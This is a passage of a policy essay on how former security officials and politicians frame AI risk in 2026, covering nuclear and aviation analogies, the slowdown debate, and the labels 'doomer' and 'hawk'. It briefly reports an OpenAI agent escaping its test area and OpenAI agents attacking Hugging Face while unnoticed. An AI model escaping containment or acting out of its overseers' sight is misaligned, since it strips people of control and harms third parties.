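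Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn are more doubtful in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody else can get. They think Chinese companies can eventually learn to replace the few foreign firms that dominate the chip industry. They also point out that even an old, crude nuclear bomb changes a country's position in the world, whereas AI becomes more useful gradually. This last point partly supports the case for chip controls, because if last year's model is much less useful than this year's, even a one-year delay is worth having.

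### What the comparison is still good for

Gibbons accepts one part of the analogy. An American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent, which makes most Americans uncomfortable and has led members of Congress to propose limits. Gibbons argues that the heads of AI companies also make decisions alone that could eventually harm millions of people, by releasing models that others then misuse. Some nuclear-armed states require more than one person to agree to a launch, and by the same reasoning, a company's chief executive should not decide alone whether a powerful model is safe to release. The comparison is imperfect because a release does its damage slowly and through other people, but that also leaves time for someone else to check. Gibbons wants the government to have that time, and thinks talk of a new Manhattan Project misdirects policy.

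Hatz defends the nuclear analogy more broadly. After reviewing 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI, Hatz concludes that most critics attack a use of it that matters less than they think. These critics show that governments cannot simply copy the IAEA, and the literature largely agrees. But nuclear history can also supply concepts, such as mutual assured destruction, which Schmidt and his co-authors used to explain how their own idea differed. It can also show what fails, as with the Baruch Plan, and make bold ideas respectable, because in the 1940s serious people proposed handing the most powerful weapon in the world to an international body.

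This is a fair defence of careful studies, but less so of speeches, because an official with one sentence has no room to say where a comparison stops. When John Ratcliffe likened AI models to "digital nuclear weapons", he conveyed the fear without any of the qualifications. Hatz also admits that the nuclear age has happened only once and can't be rerun. We can't know whether the treaties prevented a war or the world was lucky.

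### Germs, hackers and aircraft

Klyman and Piliero, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), prefer cyberspace, outer space and biological weapons to the precedents officials cite. They want governments to agree on responsible behaviour instead of trying to restrict AI tightly. States would limit the use of AI in influence operations, require companies to assess risks, and take responsibility for what those companies do. They would also share safety technology with opponents, as the Americans and Soviets shared ways of restricting access to nuclear weapons.

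Biological weapons resemble AI models in that a germ can multiply and a small laboratory can handle it. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans these weapons completely but has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge programme after signing it. That record is discouraging for people who want a ban on superintelligence, though norms may have kept many other countries from developing such weapons.

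Cyber policy suggests assuming that dangerous tools will spread and concentrating on defence. The Five Eyes agencies gave essentially this advice in June 2026. The approach suits the threat of misuse by hackers, but it would do little to reassure someone who fears an AI system that nobody can switch off.

Horowitz and Kahn point to bodies that set standards for useful technologies, including the International Civil Aviation Organization. Aviation became safe largely through certifying aircraft before they fly and investigating accidents openly. One of the studies Hatz reviews recommends that AI developers decide in advance which events they must report. These could include incidents like the OpenAI agent's escape from its test area in July 2026.

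Aviation's method assumes that people survive accidents and learn from them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject that assumption for superintelligence, and if they are right, aviation is the wrong model for it. But aviation is a better model than the atomic bomb for the AI failures that have happened so far. Those failures were serious, the companies could still investigate them, and an independent investigator would have had plenty to examine.

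## How the warnings are labelled and answered in policy debate

Former officials tend to pick the historical precedent that supports their remedy, and their opponents often reply with a label. In the dispute over slowing AI development between September and December 2026, critics called people who feared losing control of AI "doomers", officials who stressed the danger from China were still called "hawks", and Donald Trump called the alarm "a hoax".

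### The call for a slowdown

On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on keeping AI in line with human goals, then put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade above 10%. The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown* reports that Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, put it at 70% without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. There is no accepted method for calculating such odds, and the gap between the two figures suggests that both depend heavily on personal judgement.

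Dario Amodei's essay followed on 12 September. He wanted AI companies to agree on safety standards and promised to let outside monitors into Anthropic. He warned that within a year a swarm of AI agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet". Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI backed him within a day.

### What people with security backgrounds said

Former officials were mostly calmer than the engineers. Ben Buchanan, the former Biden adviser who had called for mandatory audits in May, told the journalists Sanger and Volz that AI was raising "urgent questions about biological risks and loss of control". He said there were only two ways to respond to exponential progress, "too early or too late", and that the world had missed its chance to be too early.

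Connor Martin used to help run the Treasury committee that screens foreign investment for security risks. In an interview that Homeland Security News Wire reprinted as *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, he said that OpenAI "effectively lost control of its technology" when its agents attacked Hugging Face. That is accurate for the period when the agents acted unnoticed, but it was not the permanent loss of control that campaigners against superintelligence fear.

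Jack Shanahan joined a panel at Johns Hopkins University's Washington campus on 11 September, the day before Amodei's essay. Hendrix (2026), who moderated, published the transcript in *AI Governance Reaches Crisis Point Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*. Shanahan joked that he would stop introducing himself as retired Air Force because he was now a "one person company". Hendrix asked the panel to set China aside for a moment and say what Congress should do. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations answered that the United States should rely on openness, due process and accountability. She complained that officials had rushed through permits for a data centre in Memphis, bypassing rules that would have protected its neighbours.

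Shanahan's record suits a discussion that starts from domestic governance. On a podcast in July 2025, he challenged the idea of an AI arms race, according to CNAS's *Scaling Laws* (2025). In CNAS's *Jack Shanahan* (2026), he described taking part in "track 2" meetings, which are unofficial talks between private experts from rival countries.

Others had been arguing for talks with Beijing since the spring. Mark Beall, the former Pentagon AI official, went to China in late April with two other researchers to discuss loss of control, which Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) call "one of the most consequential risks of our time" in *Ahead of Beijing*. David Meale, once the second most senior American diplomat in Beijing, wanted AI governance to be "a defining issue" when Trump met Xi Jinping in May, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*.

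Serving officials stayed close to the president's position. Népszava's *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt* reports that the Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, called AI a race the United States cannot lose. Sean Cairncross, the White House cyber director, spoke at a conference that week about balancing innovation with security, but did not directly address the agents that had broken loose. Michael Garcia, who left the government's main cybersecurity agency in June, told Sanger and Volz that some officials wanted to do more about AI safety, but "there is a fear of getting ahead of the president."

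### "Whoever wins AI wins"

Trump gave the administration's main answer two days before Amodei's essay. When a reporter asked whether he was concerned about AI leading to human extinction, he said no, but that he worried the country would be in "a very bad position" if it failed to win. On 13 September he told reporters at his Irish golf course, "Whoever wins AI wins." The next day he wrote that the only control AI needed was a strong and smart president. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies could "self-regulate", and that rushed rules would mean losing "the race to China".

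The argument about China has some force. Amodei had asked for a slowdown across the industry and the world, not the "unilateral disarmament" that the Pentagon's Cameron Stanley described. But Trump and Xi did not agree to slow down when they met later that month, and without China an American slowdown would have been unilateral in practice. China called the idea a "Cold War tactic", according to the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

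How much a country loses by slowing down alone depends on the size of its lead. Trump said that the United States was ahead "by a pretty good period" and took this as a reason to keep going. But a country with a long lead can also give up some of it for safety.

Sanger and Volz contrast Trump's attitude with the "1 percent doctrine" of Dick Cheney, vice president at the time of the September 2001 attacks. Cheney held that the government had to act against a catastrophic threat even if it was very unlikely. Hubinger's estimate is more than ten times Cheney's 1%. People who reasoned this way in 2001 were called hawks, while those who do so in 2026 are called doomers, probably because the remedy is now to restrain American companies instead of attacking a foreign enemy. Campaigners have reason to be wary of the precedent, since similar reasoning helped lead the United States to invade Iraq over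 weapons that did not exist.

### The charge that companies want the rules

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told Fox News that Coxon's warnings were part of a coordinated media operation "designed to scare the public" and bring in onerous regulation. According to Common Dreams, Vice President JD Vance called companies' requests for government regulation a Trojan horse.

Both remarks resemble the charge of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. The editors of National Review, a conservative magazine, made the case more fully. They were suspicious of "early movers who call for government regulation", because Amodei and Sam Altman would benefit if the government were "to entrench them as virtual utilities".

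The suspicion that AI companies issue these warnings out of self-interest is reasonable, and it is a good reason to write rules that apply only to the largest developers. But it does not explain why a company would ask to slow down its own products, and even a selfish motive would not show that the danger is imaginary. The suspicion also fits former officials poorly, since most of them have no AI company to protect.

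### Bannon against the White House

Some of Trump's supporters rejected the administration's answer. His former chief strategist Steve Bannon and the broadcaster Tucker Carlson have attacked the technology industry's political power and warned about lost jobs and harm to children. In September Bannon joined Bernie Sanders at a Washington conference to call for restrictions on AI. Sanders wanted an immediate pause, a permanent ban on superintelligence and a treaty with China, while Bannon wanted slower development, a national regulator and a complete break with China on AI.

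In a speech quoted in Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing*, Bannon asked, "So why are we letting the Chinese Communist Party drive us?" His position undermines the assumption that anyone who wants to slow AI development must be soft on China. On this view, the United States could slow down and still keep its lead if American chips and know-how stopped reaching Chinese companies. That may overestimate how much China depends on American technology, but safety campaigners who signed the June letter on chip controls use the same reasoning.

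In Congress, the Republican senator John Kennedy proposed requiring a "kill switch" in AI models, while House Democrats demanded that leaders cancel a recess to pass new rules. Support for some restriction therefore extended into Trump's party, though its leaders opposed it.

### Do security officials form a camp?

The Texas Public Radio page carries a guide to the debate's factions from NPR, the American public radio network. It describes accelerationists and the "tech right", the populist right, "safetyists", effective altruists (a movement that funds work on large-scale risks), critics concerned with AI ethics, and people who see AI as a normal technology. None of these groups is made up of security officials.

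The officials in the earlier cases would fall into several of the guide's camps. David Feith shares the tech right's wish for light regulation and American dominance, but wants to withhold chips that Sacks and Nvidia's Jensen Huang wanted to sell. Des Browne and Jon Wolfsthal are close to the safetyists. The retired commanders who supported Anthropic in court were concerned about mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, both of which the guide assigns to the ethics camp. Bannon, a former White House strategist, represents the populist right.

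The guide's categories are rough. It defines a safetyist as someone who publicly campaigns for a halt, yet it lists Eliezer Yudkowsky, who does so, as an effective altruist. Reclassifying him would not change how the officials are spread across the categories. They are linked less by category than by a habit of asking who the adversary is, who gives the order and how anyone could verify an agreement.

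"Hawk" has also become harder to use precisely. In July, Robert Wright's podcast, listed in NonZero Newsletter (2026), discussed why there were so many "China-hawk AI-safety-hawks". The phrase uses "hawk" for someone tough on Beijing and for someone tough on AI companies, and Bannon is both.

### How "doomer" spread

Tyler Johnston, an advocate for AI safety, tried to trace the source of the insults in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026). He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 Twitter posts, identified dozens of accounts and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" and linking AI safety to the "woke left". All nine had existed for a long time, but they spiked after Coxon resigned.

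Johnston traced much of the activity to accounts with ties to the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and political groups that the AI industry supports. A Pentagon account wrote that America wanted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and the White House reposted it. But Johnston also found active critics with no known industry ties, and a few critics on the left who dismissed the fears as company hype.

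Johnston searched for attacks, so his results can't show how common they were compared with posts supporting the warnings. Shared interests and similar wording are also weak evidence of coordination, and Johnston accepts that well-funded groups are promoting the warnings too. The Pentagon post is the most relevant finding for former officials, because their old department was now labelling its critics. A retired officer who still advises the military has an obvious reason to avoid anything that might attract the same label.

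### Does talk of a race block regulation?

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that governments have accepted a "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that extra speed always does more for national security than oversight could. In May 2025, for example, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws after supporters warned of losing to China, though it never became law.

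Abiri tests three assumptions behind this belief:

- **A lead lasts.** He replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months.
- **Rules slow companies down.** He replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and credits environmental standards with helping to create Tesla and the Chinese carmaker BYD.
- **Racing without rules makes a country safer.** He replies that it gives adversaries better tools for disinformation and hacking, then for biological weapons, and eventually leads to systems that nobody can control.

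His first reply is his best, and it has held up, given how quickly Chinese open-weight models followed American ones in 2026. But if AI begins to improve itself, a lead of a few months could become permanent, and past gaps would be a poor guide to future ones. A hawk who expects this has a good reason to race. The same scenario carries the greatest danger of losing control of AI, so it also strengthens the case for oversight.

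The car example is weaker. Emissions standards changed what manufacturers built but were not meant to slow them down, whereas Amodei explicitly wanted slower progress. Even if Abiri is right that most rules cost little, it does not follow that a slowdown would also cost little.

Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* makes a more political version of the criticism, calling the China threat "nothing more than a performative manipulation". It quotes the investor Kevin O'Leary, who was facing opposition to his planned data centre in Utah, as saying that anyone who wanted China to lead should "just stop building data centers". This is good evidence that businesses use fear of China to win local arguments, but it doesn't show that the fear is baseless, since Chinese military institutions have sought restricted American chips.

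Former officials can reply that they use the language of a race and still ask for rules. Buchanan wanted compulsory audits and tighter chip controls, which are themselves regulation. The March letter defending Anthropic called AI a race that the country "cannot afford to lose". Meink said almost the same thing in September in support of the opposite side, so the phrase alone does not commit a speaker to deregulation. The criticism applies much better to Johnson, who used the race as a reason to pass no rules.

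Competition can also coexist with limited cooperation. Carnegie Endowment (2026) considers a grand bargain with China neither realistic nor desirable, but recommends talks on only the most extreme risks. It notes that the Shanghai AI Lab now runs its own tests for these risks, and that an Anthropic co-founder found the results similar to his company's. Sullivan and Finer take much the same approach.

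### Do security arguments lower safety standards?

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that talk of an arms race and of extinction lets AI companies and safety groups replace established engineering standards with looser ones of their own. A "safety case" used to mean evidence that a system met a fixed limit on harm. They say AI developers now use such terms for claims that nobody can verify.

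They draw on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later developed methods for judging the risks of nuclear power. Starr thought that in a democracy, experts should measure a risk, and the public and its representatives should decide how much of it to accept. He suggested that nuclear power should never expose people to a risk of more than about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk they already accept in everyday life.

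Hubinger's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction over ten years is about 1% a year, or an average of 10,000 deaths a year per million people. That is 100 times Starr's limit, and even a 1% chance over the decade would be ten times too high. So a warning about extinction, if people believed it, should lead to stricter standards than those of the nuclear industry. Khlaaf would probably object to using Hubinger's estimate. In Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*, a Romanian account of a November article in WIRED, she says that people often discuss extinction without measurable evidence. She worries more about AI models running nuclear systems, where engineers can identify specific failures and test for them.

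Khlaaf and Myers West also describe how a focus on national survival can hide harm to individuals. Starr distinguished the chance of an event that kills many people from the yearly chance that any one person dies. He thought autocratic governments and armed forces concentrate on the first to protect the state, while democracies weigh both. A military planner who thinks only about defeat by China may overlook the risk that a faulty targeting system will kill a family.

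The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 is almost exactly what the two researchers feared, because it ranks the risk of moving too slowly above the risk of imperfect alignment. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, similarly complained in September that the Pentagon could assess AI risks very well but had so far avoided doing so.

The criticism fits former officials less well. Shanahan said that language models were not ready for national security work, and he sits on a National Academies committee on testing AI under operational conditions for the Air Force. The March signers asked Congress to limit surveillance as well as weapons. The two researchers also group AI safety organisations with those who want faster military adoption, but safety campaigners spent the autumn of 2026 calling for a slowdown.

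### Who pays the speakers

Critics also point to the officials' jobs and clients. According to his profile at the think tank CNAS, John (Jack) N.T. Shanahan works as a consultant on the use of AI for national security. James Baker, formerly of the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, now works for Anthropic, and Dean Ball, Trump's former AI adviser, now works for OpenAI. Buchanan has co-written a forthcoming book on superintelligence and great-power rivalry, so he too benefits from public interest in the subject.

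These ties don't all favour the same conclusion. Shanahan, a consultant on military AI, gains if the armed forces buy more of it, yet he opposed putting language models in autonomous weapons. Baker's warnings suit Anthropic, but Ball's call for compulsory audits does not obviously suit OpenAI. Readers can look for independent evidence when a speaker has an interest, and give extra weight to what the speaker says against it.

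Retired officials' fees are also small beside the money companies spend. By May 2026, rival political groups aligned with Anthropic and OpenAI were spending millions of dollars on election campaigns, according to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded Leading the Future, which supports candidates who favour AI and opposes those who want regulation. Garcia said that when technology executives disliked a planned policy, they would call the US president, and the policy was then changed or dropped. If he is right, a call from a company's chief executive can influence policy more than a letter from thirty former officials.

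Left-wing critics say the AI industry uses warnings about China to avoid regulation, while conservatives say it uses warnings about human extinction to bring regulation about. Both can be partly right because the industry is divided over regulation.

### What governments mean by "safety"

In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (January 2026), Guo and Zhang compared how official texts from the United States, the European Union and China discuss AI, to find out why governments that share words such as "safety" and "risk" write such different rules. The texts dated from 2023 to 2025 and included the EU's AI Act, Joe Biden's executive order on AI and China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

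The software moved a 15-word window through each set of texts and recorded which terms appeared together. It then scored each pair. A score of 0 meant the terms appeared together no more often than chance would predict, and 1 meant they always appeared together. Another measure identified the terms with the most connections.

| | Most connected term | Closest to "safety" (score) | What safety mainly means |
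|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | High risk | Health (0.52) | A product that meets legal requirements |
| United States | Risk | Robustness (0.38) | A system that works reliably |
| China | *Anquan*, which means both safety and security | Stability (0.24) | Social and political order |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same words but regulate different things. That would matter for the talks that Trump and Xi agreed to in September, since negotiators could sign a sentence about "safety" and each mean something different by it. The finding also suggests that American policy texts in those years treated AI more as an engineering problem than as a threat to national survival, whatever politicians said in speeches.

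The American result is weakly supported, however. A 15-word window that moves one word at a time counts each occurrence of a word 15 times. In Guo and Zhang's figures, only 15 American windows contain "robustness", so the word seems to appear once, right next to "safety". "Reliability", the second closest term, also seems to appear only once. The European link with "health" is much better supported, because that word appears in 975 windows.

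The texts are also dated. Trump revoked Biden's order on returning to office. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes his administration's approach by the middle of 2026 as voluntary and focused on security and promoting adoption. By then the EU had postponed parts of its AI Act. Guo and Zhang also acknowledge that official texts may differ from what regulators do.

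### Does a general persuade anyone?

Campaigners recruit retired admirals because they assume the public will listen to them. No published experiment seems to have tested this assumption for AI. The studies of retired generals' statements concerned party politics.

The closest evidence compares messages rather than speakers. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI Risk Communication for Public Mobilization* tested several themes on 1,063 people. Warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and warnings about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. A former defence secretary who warns of extinction may therefore be using the least effective message, though the public's trust in the speaker could make it work.

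A proper test would show randomly assigned groups the same warning, attributed to a retired general, a computer scientist, a company executive or no one, and then ask which policies they supported. Researchers would need to repeat it with congressional staff, because former officials write mostly to Congress and the courts, where their warnings may have a different effect than on the public.

### Which danger earns which label

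The dispute and the earlier cases suggest a fairly consistent pattern.

| Danger | Usual label | Usual answer from opponents |
|---|---|---|
| A rival gains the advantage | Hawk | Selling to China keeps it dependent, or the race is a pretext |
| Misuse by criminals or hostile states | Neither | The claims are exaggerated, or the remedy is badly designed |
| Loss of control | Doomer | China will win if America slows down |
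| War by mistake | Neither | Machines can reduce human error |
| Surveillance by one's own government | Neither | The law already forbids it, and companies should not decide |

As with the warnings about Mythos, the label often depends more on the proposed remedy than on the danger described. Buchanan and Martin both spoke of losing control of AI, but neither fits the stereotype of a doomer, and Martin's subject had been foreign investment. People mostly use "doomer" for those who want companies to slow down or stop. Warnings about misuse attract neither label, even when the news is alarming. The headlines that Hendrix read to his panel included reports that Iran had used an Anthropic model to target American warships, and that the Houthis in Yemen had tried to use one to build ballistic missiles.

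People who warn about domestic surveillance are rarely labelled hawks or doomers, but defenders of the technology can turn the concern into an argument about China. Alex Karp, who runs the data company Palantir, acknowledged the "huge dangers" of surveillance and then said that Americans would have "far fewer rights" if their country lost its lead. Critics of surveillance then have to answer the point about China before they can return to their Fourth Amendment objections.

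The labels attached to these warnings may not last. On 19 November the military news site Defense One filed a story about superintelligence under "Threats", the section where it covers foreign armies (Croxton 2026, *'I was seriously wrong'*). Alexandr Wang urged Trump in 2025 to win the "AI War". By November 2026 he was Meta's chief AI officer, and Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes him warning that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI.
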